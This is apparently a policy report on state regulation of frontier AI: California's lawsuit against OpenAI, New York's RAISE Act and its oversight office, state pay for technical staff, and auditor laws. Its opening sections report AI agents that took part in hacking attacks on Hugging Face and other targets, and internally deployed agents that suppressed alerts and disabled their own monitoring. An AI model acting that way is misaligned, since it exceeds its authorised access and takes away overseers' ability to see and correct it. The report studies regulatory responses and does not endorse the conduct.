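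OpenAI also says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own AI systems. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* notes that Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well, though he hasn't sued it so far. Other labs' failures might suggest the problem is hard to solve, but they wouldn't excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI.

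### What the state could win

The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August. At that rate, about $76,000 a minute, OpenAI takes in $200,000 in less than three minutes.

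The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The table shows four ways to calculate the penalty against one defendant. The last assumes, purely for illustration, that OpenAI misled a million customers.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty | Time for OpenAI to take in that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | Under 3 minutes |
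| An agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | 23 minutes |
| An "attacker action" in Hugging Face's technical report | 17,000 | $42.5 million | About 9 hours |
| A misled customer | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | About 23 days |

California courts have accepted very large numbers of violations in deceptive marketing cases. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. The state's allegation that OpenAI deceived the public could therefore bring far larger penalties than its allegations about the agents. But the state would have to show that assurances about research testing reached a large number of people, which may be difficult because most of OpenAI's customers were buying a chatbot.

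The state also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Both amounts could be difficult to calculate because an internal test produces no revenue directly. The state would have to connect the testing, or the statements about it, to later sales.

A court order could matter more than the money. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of agents and other safeguards, and that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, could produce a fuller account of what happened.

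In discovery, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Discovery could therefore produce records that the subpoena hasn't. But Myrow points out that a settlement could end the process early, and the evidence may arrive long after OpenAI has replaced the models involved. The AG's office would also need people who can read agent logs, or the money to hire outside experts.

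An injunction would raise the same problem for longer, because someone would have to define adequate monitoring and then check that OpenAI is doing it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta himself cites OpenAI research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He also cites the company's October disclosure that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Safeguards that a judge approves for one generation of models might not be enough for the next.

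### Why the chatbot suits are easier to bring

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed. These cases concern a product that people in those states used, and the AGs can point to specific people they say it hurt. Florida was the first to sue, on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and puts the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation, four times California's. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians.

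The most prominent example in Florida's case is the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a student killed two people and wounded six. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that court documents revealed more than 270 messages between the gunman and ChatGPT. Florida can therefore show a court a conversation, a user and identifiable victims. It still has to prove that the chatbot contributed to the violence, which OpenAI can dispute, but lawyers and juries have long experience with whether a product caused an injury. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, did not depend on anyone in Florida using the unreleased model, and the best evidence of how OpenAI lost control of it is inside the company.

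The chatbot cases also fit the way state attorneys general usually work together. In June, 42 were jointly investigating OpenAI, and New York served a subpoena for records on advertising, user data, minors and internal policies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). A consumer protection lawyer can read an advertising policy without an engineer's help, and a joint investigation lets offices share the work.

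Florida has since tried to connect the agents' attacks to its consumer case. The state asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, 2026). It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable. Uthmeier cites the attack on Hugging Face, the hack of RubyGems (a site that distributes software packages) and the Australian intrusion. But the restriction on new models would reach far beyond Florida, and to justify it he has to persuade a Florida court that the way OpenAI develops models in California endangers Floridians.

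## New York's RAISE Act and its office in the financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 without a dedicated office, and gained one in the negotiations that weakened the rest of the bill. California's legislature, by contrast, removed a planned AI regulator from SB 1047 before passing it. The New York office administers the act from within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

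### From the June 2025 bill to the law

The June 2025 bill banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Developers had to test for that risk before release, but the bill did not specify how much risk was unreasonable (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*).

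Under the ban, a developer would have decided for itself whether it could release a model, without needing approval in advance, and the attorney general could have sued if she disagreed. That resembles negligence law, in which a court decides afterwards whether someone took reasonable care. Courts can usually compare a defendant with many others in the same trade, but here they would have had only a handful of companies, most of them using tests they had designed themselves. Still, a developer that may have to defend a release in court has a reason to delay one it has doubts about.

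Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had first proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. The rewrite was a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes a law the governor has just signed. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, the amendment passed on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, around March 19, so its ban may technically have been in force for about a week.

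| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Trains frontier models and has over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm the law addresses | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
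| Incident report | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Dedicated office | None | Office within DFS |

The new definitions leave out some companies that the old ones covered, such as a lab that spends heavily on training but has no revenue. The June bill also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such rule, so a cheap model with abilities similar to the larger one's can stay below the computing threshold.

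The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't postpone a report by leaving its investigation unfinished. But the act defines a critical safety incident in the same terms as SB 53. If Cal OES was right that the Hugging Face attack fell outside that definition, New York's act would not have required a report either.

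### What the office can do

The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the office's powers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs.

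The statement that developers file with the office covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. Although the requirement resembles licensing, nothing in the act lets the office refuse a statement because a developer's models are unsafe. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50 percent or more, and most large public companies have no such owner. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

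The office has to publish the names of the developers that file. This official list should replace outside estimates of how many large frontier developers there are, at least for those that accept that the law covers them.

A company that doesn't file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, which the office can impose itself after a hearing. At the revenue rate reported in August, OpenAI takes in $1,000 in under a second. The attorney general can seek a larger penalty, up to $1 million, when a large developer fails to submit a required document, and the disclosure statement arguably counts as one. She can also ask a court, under New York's Executive Law, to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. The state has not explained which of these options it would use, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to give details about enforcement against companies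 that fail to register.

As in California, large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter, so summaries for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30. A developer can propose another schedule, but the office has to agree to it. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and consider passing them to the attorney general, but it doesn't have to pass them on.

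The office's most useful power may be rulemaking. The act authorizes rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements for information after a critical safety incident. The office could probably use a rule to require developers to hand over an agent's logs after an incident, which would give it evidence that a short written statement leaves out.

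A rule requiring reports of less serious losses of control would be easier to challenge. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state agency's smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could argue that the legislature chose a narrow definition of an incident and that the office can't widen it. The office could answer that the act invites additional reporting and that the act's list of examples is expressly not exhaustive.

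Cal OES has much less authority, since it can receive, review and share reports but can't charge developers fees, fine them or write general rules. Neither office has express power to inspect a developer or stop a model.

### Who pays for it

SB 53 came with no appropriation for its enforcement. In New York, DFS charges large frontier developers for the operating expenses of administering the RAISE Act, including indirect costs, and divides the total among them in "pro rata shares".

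The act doesn't say what the shares are proportional to. Suppose that the office costs $5 million a year and seven companies register. Three belong to conglomerates with $300 billion in annual revenue each. The other four are AI companies with revenues of $40 billion, $40 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. Together the seven take in $1 trillion. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the method:

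| Company's annual revenue | Its bill with equal shares | Its bill in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion (three companies) | $714,286 each | $1.5 million each |
| $40 billion (two companies) | $714,286 each | $200,000 each |
| $15 billion | $714,286 | $75,000 |
| $5 billion | $714,286 | $25,000 |

The smallest company would pay almost 29 times as much with equal shares as with shares based on revenue. The conglomerates would object to revenue-based shares, since most of their revenue has nothing to do with frontier models. DFS could also count only revenue from New York, much as it charges the state's insurers according to the premiums they collect there.

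By either method, the assessments are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Even $714,286 is about 0.014 percent of the smallest company's. If the office doubled its budget to hire engineers, the companies' bills would double and taxpayers would pay nothing extra. This removes a common reason for understaffing a regulator, but the legislature still has to authorize the spending and DFS has to find people to hire. The assessments probably don't pay for the attorney general's lawsuits, because they cover only the cost of administering the act.

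### How far the office has got

Hochul announced DIGIT in January 2026 to coordinate the state's work on frontier AI, online safety, social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). The other four subjects affect far more New Yorkers from day to day than catastrophic risk from frontier AI does, and they could take up much of a small office's time.

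The office made its first full-time hire on September 21, nine months after Hochul signed the act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Marc Gilman became deputy director, responsible for putting the RAISE Act into practice. Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. He is well qualified to check whether a company has made its required filings and followed its published framework, which is a different job from judging whether its tests measure the right thing.

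Gilman works with DFS employees who specialize in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI. They were already preparing for the law, and the governor promised more full-time staff "in the coming weeks and months", according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state's technology office and its homeland security division are also helping. It is unclear how many people have joined since September, what posts the office has advertised or what its budget is.

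The registration portal opened in November. It is also unclear how many developers have used it and whether the office has proposed any rules. New York normally requires 60 days of public comment on a proposed rule. Unless the office proposed its rules by the start of November or uses the emergency procedure, it will have to begin in January with only the statute and its own guidance.

On November 10 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. The center will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. It is backed by $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a public-private research consortium.

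That is a lot of expertise for a state to have within reach, even if most of the 80 will presumably work on it part-time. The center's access to information is weaker, because Engadget reports that it can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models. DIGIT will receive confidential summaries about those models and may send them to other governmental entities. A center at a state university could well qualify, but it is unclear whether DIGIT intends to share the summaries.

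Attorney General Letitia James has been preparing separately. In September her office publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers. On November 17, the day after California sued OpenAI, she announced an AI enforcement unit. Only she can sue for the RAISE Act's million-dollar penalties, so DIGIT depends on that unit whenever a developer resists.

### What a financial regulator brings

DFS already runs a similar reporting system. Since 2017, its cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, has required banks, insurers and other licensed firms to maintain a security program, certify their compliance every year and report certain incidents within 72 hours. DFS also penalizes firms that don't comply. In January 2025, PayPal paid DFS $2 million over security failures that exposed customers' Social Security numbers.

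Much of that experience carries over to AI developers. DFS staff know how to receive a report from a company that is still working out what happened, ask follow-up questions and keep the answers confidential. They can also assess how well a developer protects its model weights, since thieves would try to steal weights in many of the same ways as bank records. The department also took on an unfamiliar technology in 2015, when it began licensing cryptocurrency businesses.

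Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent of DFS when Hochul signed the act, had worked on policy for financial technology and AI at the Federal Reserve. But the department's experience is mostly with companies that use AI. In the governor's announcement of the law, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Asrow described DFS as a leader in rules for how financial companies adopt AI. Checking whether an insurer's pricing model treats customers unfairly requires different evidence from checking whether a coding agent can disable its own monitoring.

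DFS's powers over banks don't extend to AI developers. Its examiners can go into a bank, read internal records and question employees even if nothing has gone wrong. They can also compare the bank's capital with a required minimum. DFS can close a failing bank, as it did with Signature Bank in March 2023. Those powers come from laws on banking and other financial services. The RAISE Act, which is in the general business law, gives DIGIT no equivalent powers and sets no numerical limit on risk that an examiner could apply.

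An AI developer also has less reason than a bank to stay on good terms with the department. A bank chartered by New York needs DFS's continued approval to operate, so it will usually fix a problem when an examiner raises it privately. A developer only has to keep its filing current and pay its bill.

The act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, has already proposed to close some of these gaps with the RAISE Act 2.0, which he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit to independent examiners licensed by the state and report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated. The bill would bring back a spending test, covering companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including well-funded labs with no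 sales.

Ben Snyder of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers so that the companies can't "run circles around them". The bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York, which would restore part of what the June 2025 ban was meant to do. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. To use that power well, its staff would have to judge how dangerous a model might become before the developer finishes training it.

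## Pay and hiring of technical staff

Ben Snyder argues that state examiners need the same technical background as company researchers. If he is right, states have to compete for staff with labs that pay far more.

### What the jobs pay

California doesn't seem to have a civil service classification for people who evaluate AI models. The closest is probably Information Technology Specialist III, which the California Department of Technology's *State IT Class Series Career Paths & Salary Ranges* (2023) labels the "Expert Advisor Level". The California Department of Human Resources' *Civil Service Pay Scale*, updated on July 21, 2026, lists the job at $9,507 to $12,740 a month, or about $114,000 to $153,000 a year, only 6 percent more than in July 2023.

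New York pays its professional staff by numbered grade. New York State Civil Service's *Information Technology Specialist 3 (NY HELPS)* puts an experienced IT specialist in grade 23. The pay tables in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil service law* (2026) set that grade's salary at $90,582 to $114,585 from spring 2026. PEF, the union for the state's professional employees, ratified a contract with matching raises on August 18, according to its *Contract Information*. Even after four more annual raises, the maximum salary for grade 23 will be $130,854 in 2030.

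Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, an advert that describes the team's plans for 2026, lists a salary of $320,000 to $850,000. The job includes building autonomous AI systems, designing tests for them and developing defenses against them. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), posted on July 10, lists $320,000. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run the work under its Preparedness Framework, at $555,000 plus equity. Anthropic's staff can also own equity, since the company offers to match their donations of it, but the research engineer advert doesn't state its value. The gap between company and state pay is therefore probably larger than the difference in salaries.

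The federal government pays somewhat more than the states, at least for senior staff. An undated U.S. Department of Justice advert for a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer/Chief Science and Technology Advisor lists a salary of $151,661 to $228,000.

| Job | Annual salary | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| New York IT Specialist 3 (grade 23) | $90,582–$114,585 | Spring 2026 |
| New York professional staff, grade 27 | $111,708–$137,590 | Spring 2026 |
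| California IT Specialist III | $114,084–$152,880 | July 2026 |
| California Air Pollution Research Specialist | $126,252–$158,076 | July 2026 |
| California Investment Director | $284,004–$425,004 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic red team engineer, Safeguards | $320,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic research engineer, Frontier Red Team | $320,000–$850,000 | 2026 |

Someone who moves from a lab to a state job would usually start at the bottom of the pay range. CareerBuilder's *Information Technology Specialist III*, a copy of a California advert, says that people new to state employment get the minimum salary. California currently cuts many employees' pay by 3 percent in exchange for five hours of leave a month. With that cut, a new IT Specialist III would earn about $110,700, roughly a third of Anthropic's minimum.

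California pays salaries like Anthropic's in a few occupations. An Investment Director can earn $425,004, and the medical director of a state hospital can earn $460,068, because the state has to compete with investment firms and private hospitals for these people. It could justify similar pay for AI evaluators on the same grounds, but it would have to persuade the legislature and the unions that a few engineers should earn more than the governor.

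### What a 25-person team would cost

The next table multiplies these salaries by 25 and leaves out benefits, equity, office costs and computing. For the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, it uses the £65,000 to £145,000 offered for most technical posts in 2025, converted at an assumed $1.30 to the pound.

| Pay scale | Everyone at the bottom | Everyone in the middle | Everyone at the top |
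|---|---|---|---|
| New York, grade 27 | $2.8 million | $3.1 million | $3.4 million |
| California, IT Specialist III | $2.9 million | $3.3 million | $3.8 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | $2.1 million | $3.4 million | $4.7 million |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | $8.0 million | $14.6 million | $21.3 million |

Paying a team at the middle of Anthropic's salary range would cost California about $11.3 million a year more than paying it at the middle of the state's own range. The total, $14.6 million, is about 1 percent of the $1.3 billion that the governor proposed for California's Department of Justice in 2026–27. In New York, the financial regulator could pass the cost on to the developers. So a state could afford a team at lab salaries. It would be harder to get permission to pay one group of civil servants more than four times what colleagues with similar job titles earn.

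The middle of the British institute's pay range is almost the same as California's, yet by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government can evidently build a strong team without matching the labs' pay. The comparison slightly overstates the states' prospects, however, because engineers generally earn less in London than in San Francisco, so the same salary is more competitive in London. The institute can also offer work on unreleased models alongside many other specialists, which no state office can do yet.

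### Staff and budgets of comparable offices

The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the $10 million that the federal testing center receives. Both test models themselves. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff by 2025, including lawyers and economists. Much of its work is reading what developers submit, but the AI Act also lets it demand access to a model and evaluate it. In 2020, California voters guaranteed the state's privacy agency $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The agency can audit companies' handling of personal data, but it doesn't test frontier models.

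California plans to enforce SB 53 with a small staff. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) describes the governor's proposal for 2026–27, which would give the Department of Justice eight posts and $2.2 million. Cal OES would get two posts and $618,000 to set up channels for incident reports and for developers' confidential risk summaries.

The subcommittee's staff recommended leaving the SB 53 money undecided at the March 5 hearing, and it is unclear what the final budget provided. The ten proposed posts are mostly for receiving documents and enforcing the law, so neither office would have a team for testing models even if the legislature approved them all.

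The Attorney General's office had wanted a larger effort under SB 69, a 2025 bill that would have required it to build expertise in AI and recruit or train legal and technical staff. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the department's estimate of 28 posts and $7 million a year. The posts would have been in its legal and operations divisions, with outside consultants supplying AI expertise and training. Two policy committees approved the bill unanimously, but the appropriations committee held it on August 29, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*.

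In November 2025, Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and technologists for investigations. By February 2026, he was expanding his office's expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). It is unclear how many people work in the program.

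California is also short of money for consumer protection cases. It has borrowed $280 million over two years from the fund that supports enforcement of the Unfair Competition Law, the basis for one of Bonta's claims against OpenAI. The state Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million in 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27. The state expects to repay the loans around 2027–28, which may be too late to pay for expert witnesses in the early stages of the OpenAI case.

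### Obstacles besides pay

California's constitution requires the state to make permanent civil service appointments on merit, through competitive examinations. Each job belongs to a classification with its own duties and pay range. The IT classifications are designed mainly for running the state's own computer systems. One advert on CareerBuilder, for instance, seeks three senior project managers under the IT Specialist III classification. Someone who has spent five years testing language models might not recognize a job advertised under these classifications as relevant, and a personnel office might not know how to score their experience.

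A recent advert from CalPERS, the California state employees' pension fund, rules out visa sponsorship, whereas Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its hires. If other departments do the same as CalPERS, they lose the many AI researchers who need a visa to work in the United States. California also requires some new employees to live in the state when they start, according to an advert on the recruitment site Handshake. This matters less than the visa restriction because Anthropic's red team also requires people to move to San Francisco.

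Conflict-of-interest rules are hardest on the people with the most relevant experience. Under California's Political Reform Act, an official can't take part in a decision that would foreseeably have a material financial effect on a company in which they have invested at least $2,000, or one that paid them at least $500 in the past 12 months. A researcher who left OpenAI for the state would have to stay out of many decisions about OpenAI for a year, and for longer if they kept their shares. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. A decision about OpenAI might also affect the value of its rivals. An office with only five to ten large developers to supervise can't easily give such a person other work.

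Restrictions on what officials can do after leaving government are less of a problem for engineers than for lawyers. California bars many former officials from representing a company before their old agency for a year after they leave, and New York's bar lasts two years. These rules would limit a lawyer who wants to represent AI companies, but an engineer could usually go back to research.

Hiring also takes time. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire nine months after the governor signed the RAISE Act. Delay does particular harm when a candidate has an offer from a lab and the models may change before the candidate starts.

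### Remedies

The British institute pays its technical staff an allowance on top of a normal civil service salary, which for senior staff can be as large as the salary. California could do something similar, or create a separate classification for model evaluators, as it has for air pollution researchers. It already makes exceptions to its rule on starting pay for new attorneys and water resource control engineers, who get a higher recruitment rate, according to the Handshake advert. Extending that rate to AI specialists could raise their starting pay only to the top of the existing range, which is less than half of Anthropic's minimum.

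A new pay system can take years to create. In 2014 Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security to design one for cybersecurity specialists, with higher salaries and faster hiring. The department didn't open it to applicants until November 2021. If a state also took seven years, the AI models its new staff had to oversee would have changed greatly by the time it began hiring.

New York has tried relaxing its hiring rules through NY HELPS, the program named in the IT specialist advert. Agencies can use it to fill certain jobs without the usual examination, which makes it easier to apply but doesn't change the salary grade.

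Fellowships are quicker to arrange. The California Council on Science and Technology already places PhD scientists and engineers in the legislature and state agencies for a year. A fellow could help an office understand an unfamiliar test, but might leave just after learning how the developers' reports work. Federal agencies can also lend employees to states under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act for up to two years, extendable by up to two more, but the federal testing center has few people to spare and the administration opposes many state AI laws.

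Contracting with universities avoids more of the obstacles. University of California employees are outside the state civil service, so the university can set its own salaries. Universities are also exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. New York is using this approach with its center at Binghamton University. Universities still can't match the pay at AI companies, and researchers who take grants or free computing from those companies have conflicts of interest. University researchers also need access to the confidential information that the state receives, or they will know little more than other outsiders.

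States could also share one team. Five states that each paid for five engineers would have the 25-person group in the example above, and candidates might prefer joining it to being the only engineer in an office of lawyers. The states would have to agree on whose pay scale applied and whose cases came first.

### Computing and CalCompute

Evaluators also need computers, though how many depends on the test. To test a released model, a state can pay for access and run most of the computation on the developer's machines. The state needs its own hardware to run a model whose weights are public, or to repeat a test at scale without the developer seeing it. To test an unreleased model, the state would need the developer's cooperation, however many computers it had.

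SB 53 created a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform meant to "expand safe and equitable AI research", in the Senate Rules Committee's words. Under the act, the platform should be part of the University of California if possible, and a report on the design is due by January 1, 2027. But the consortium's work depends on whether the legislature appropriates money for it. CalCompute is primarily for research, and the act doesn't reserve any of it for Cal OES or the Attorney General. New York is further ahead, because its Binghamton center can already use Empire AI's computers.

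### Whether a disclosure law needs engineers

California arguably doesn't need 25 engineers to enforce SB 53. The act mostly requires companies to publish documents, follow them and report certain events. Lawyers and analysts can check whether a framework covers the ten required subjects or whether a report arrived within 15 days. There is also little to read. If five to ten developers each send a quarterly summary of internal risks, Cal OES receives 20 to 40 a year. The state can also offer competitive pay more easily to lawyers than to engineers. CalHR's *Exempt Pay Scale* (2026) lists the general counsel of the Department of Cannabis Control, an appointed post outside the civil service, at up to $218,256 a year.

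Lawyers can handle most of the paperwork, but both public disputes under SB 53 so far have involved technical questions that lawyers couldn't answer alone. They would need technical staff to judge OpenAI's proxy tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, and to work out from the agents' logs whether the agents had deceived OpenAI during the Hugging Face attack.

Someone in the office has to notice when a confident summary rests on a weak test, because a consultant hired after the lawyers have spotted a problem comes too late to do so. For a particular case, the state can hire consultants, as the Department of Justice planned to do, and courts are used to expert witnesses.

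Three or four engineers working with the lawyers would probably be enough for SB 53 as written. Routine testing of models, or the examinations that the RAISE Act 2.0 proposes, would require many more engineers. Four engineers at Anthropic's minimum salary would cost $1.28 million a year, a little over half of what the governor proposed for SB 53 enforcement at the Department of Justice. For a team of that size, California could match the bottom of Anthropic's salary range without a large new budget, if its pay rules allowed it.

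## Outside auditors in Illinois and California

A state that can't hire enough engineers can make AI companies pay for outside ones. A private auditor tests a company's models or checks its safety documents, and the state decides who may do this work and what they must report. Public companies similarly pay accounting firms to audit their books. Because the developers pay, auditors can offer salaries that state pay scales don't allow. Illinois has made audits of frontier developers mandatory, while California has so far only created a system for approving auditors.

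### What the laws require

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require one. None of the large developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so an auditor's findings could be the most detailed account of these companies that Illinois officials ever see.

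An audit's usefulness to a state depends on the standard the auditor applies and on whether officials can read the full report. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company that promised little can pass easily. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and let the attorney general request the unredacted report, according to the text on the legislative tracking site Legiplex. Developers would have had to keep that report for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

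California's legislature approved two bills about auditors in 2026, and Newsom signed both on September 9. SB 813, which passed the Assembly 67 to 6 according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, creates a status called independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a private body that the state recognizes as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the tests used to assess them. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, selects and regulates IVOs. It must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature.

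The official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describes duties for the agency and the IVOs but none for developers. A developer doesn't have to hire an IVO, and an evaluator doesn't have to become one. Companies could pay for independent testing before the law, as CIO Dive points out, so SB 813 adds only the state's approval of the tester.

The original bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. The attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and if someone sued a certified developer for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier. Lawmakers removed the presumption, which leaves developers with mostly commercial reasons to hire an IVO, such as a request from a customer or insurer.

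They also moved the job of choosing the organizations from the attorney general to a proposed commission, and then to the existing agency. One version would have let the commission charge applicants fees to cover its costs, but the digest of the final act does not mention this power.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), describes minimum standards for audits conducted under state statutes. If the final law has the same scope, it will do little for frontier models at first, because no California statute requires anyone to audit them. Auditors that California approves may do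 their first compulsory work under Illinois law, if they also meet that state's requirements.

Newsom sped up the implementation of both laws on September 18. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the agency to post its criteria and application procedures for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and to set up the auditor registry by December 1, 2027. An IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after the state approves the IVO, so the legislature can't count on receiving one before May 2028, even if the agency approves an applicant on the day it posts the criteria.

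Both deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order, though the deadlines in the two statutes would still apply.

### The November 2026 proposals

The order also directed the Government Operations Agency to study four changes to the law. Three would require large developers to host IVOs in their labs, have them verify state-mandated safety documents, and build a "kill switch" that an IVO tests regularly. The fourth would add loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report.

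The agency responded on November 16 with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it prepared with Cal OES and four outside experts. The experts include Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI testing institute, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

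None of the report's proposals is law. The table compares the main ones with the law as of early December 2026, using accounts from CalMatters, the governor's office and UA.News (*California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

| Subject | California law now | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline |
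| Independent testing | Voluntary | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Control of auditors | The state will approve IVOs and register auditors | The state licenses IVOs, can revoke a license, and might assign them to companies |
| Audit findings | No duty to give them to the state | Unredacted findings go to the state |
| Most critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours |
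| Protected whistleblowers | Employees in certain safety roles | Contractors and former employees too |
| Using AI to develop AI | No limit | Developers disclose the computing power used, and the state can impose limits |
| Emergency shutdown | No power to order one | The state can order one immediately |
| Money for CalCompute | Depends on the legislature | A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors |

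The main weakness of auditing under SB 53 is that the company writes the document an auditor would check it against. The proposed state standards would address this, but someone at the state would first have to write them and decide how strict they should be. CalMatters reports that they would refer to national and international standards, which would save some of that work.

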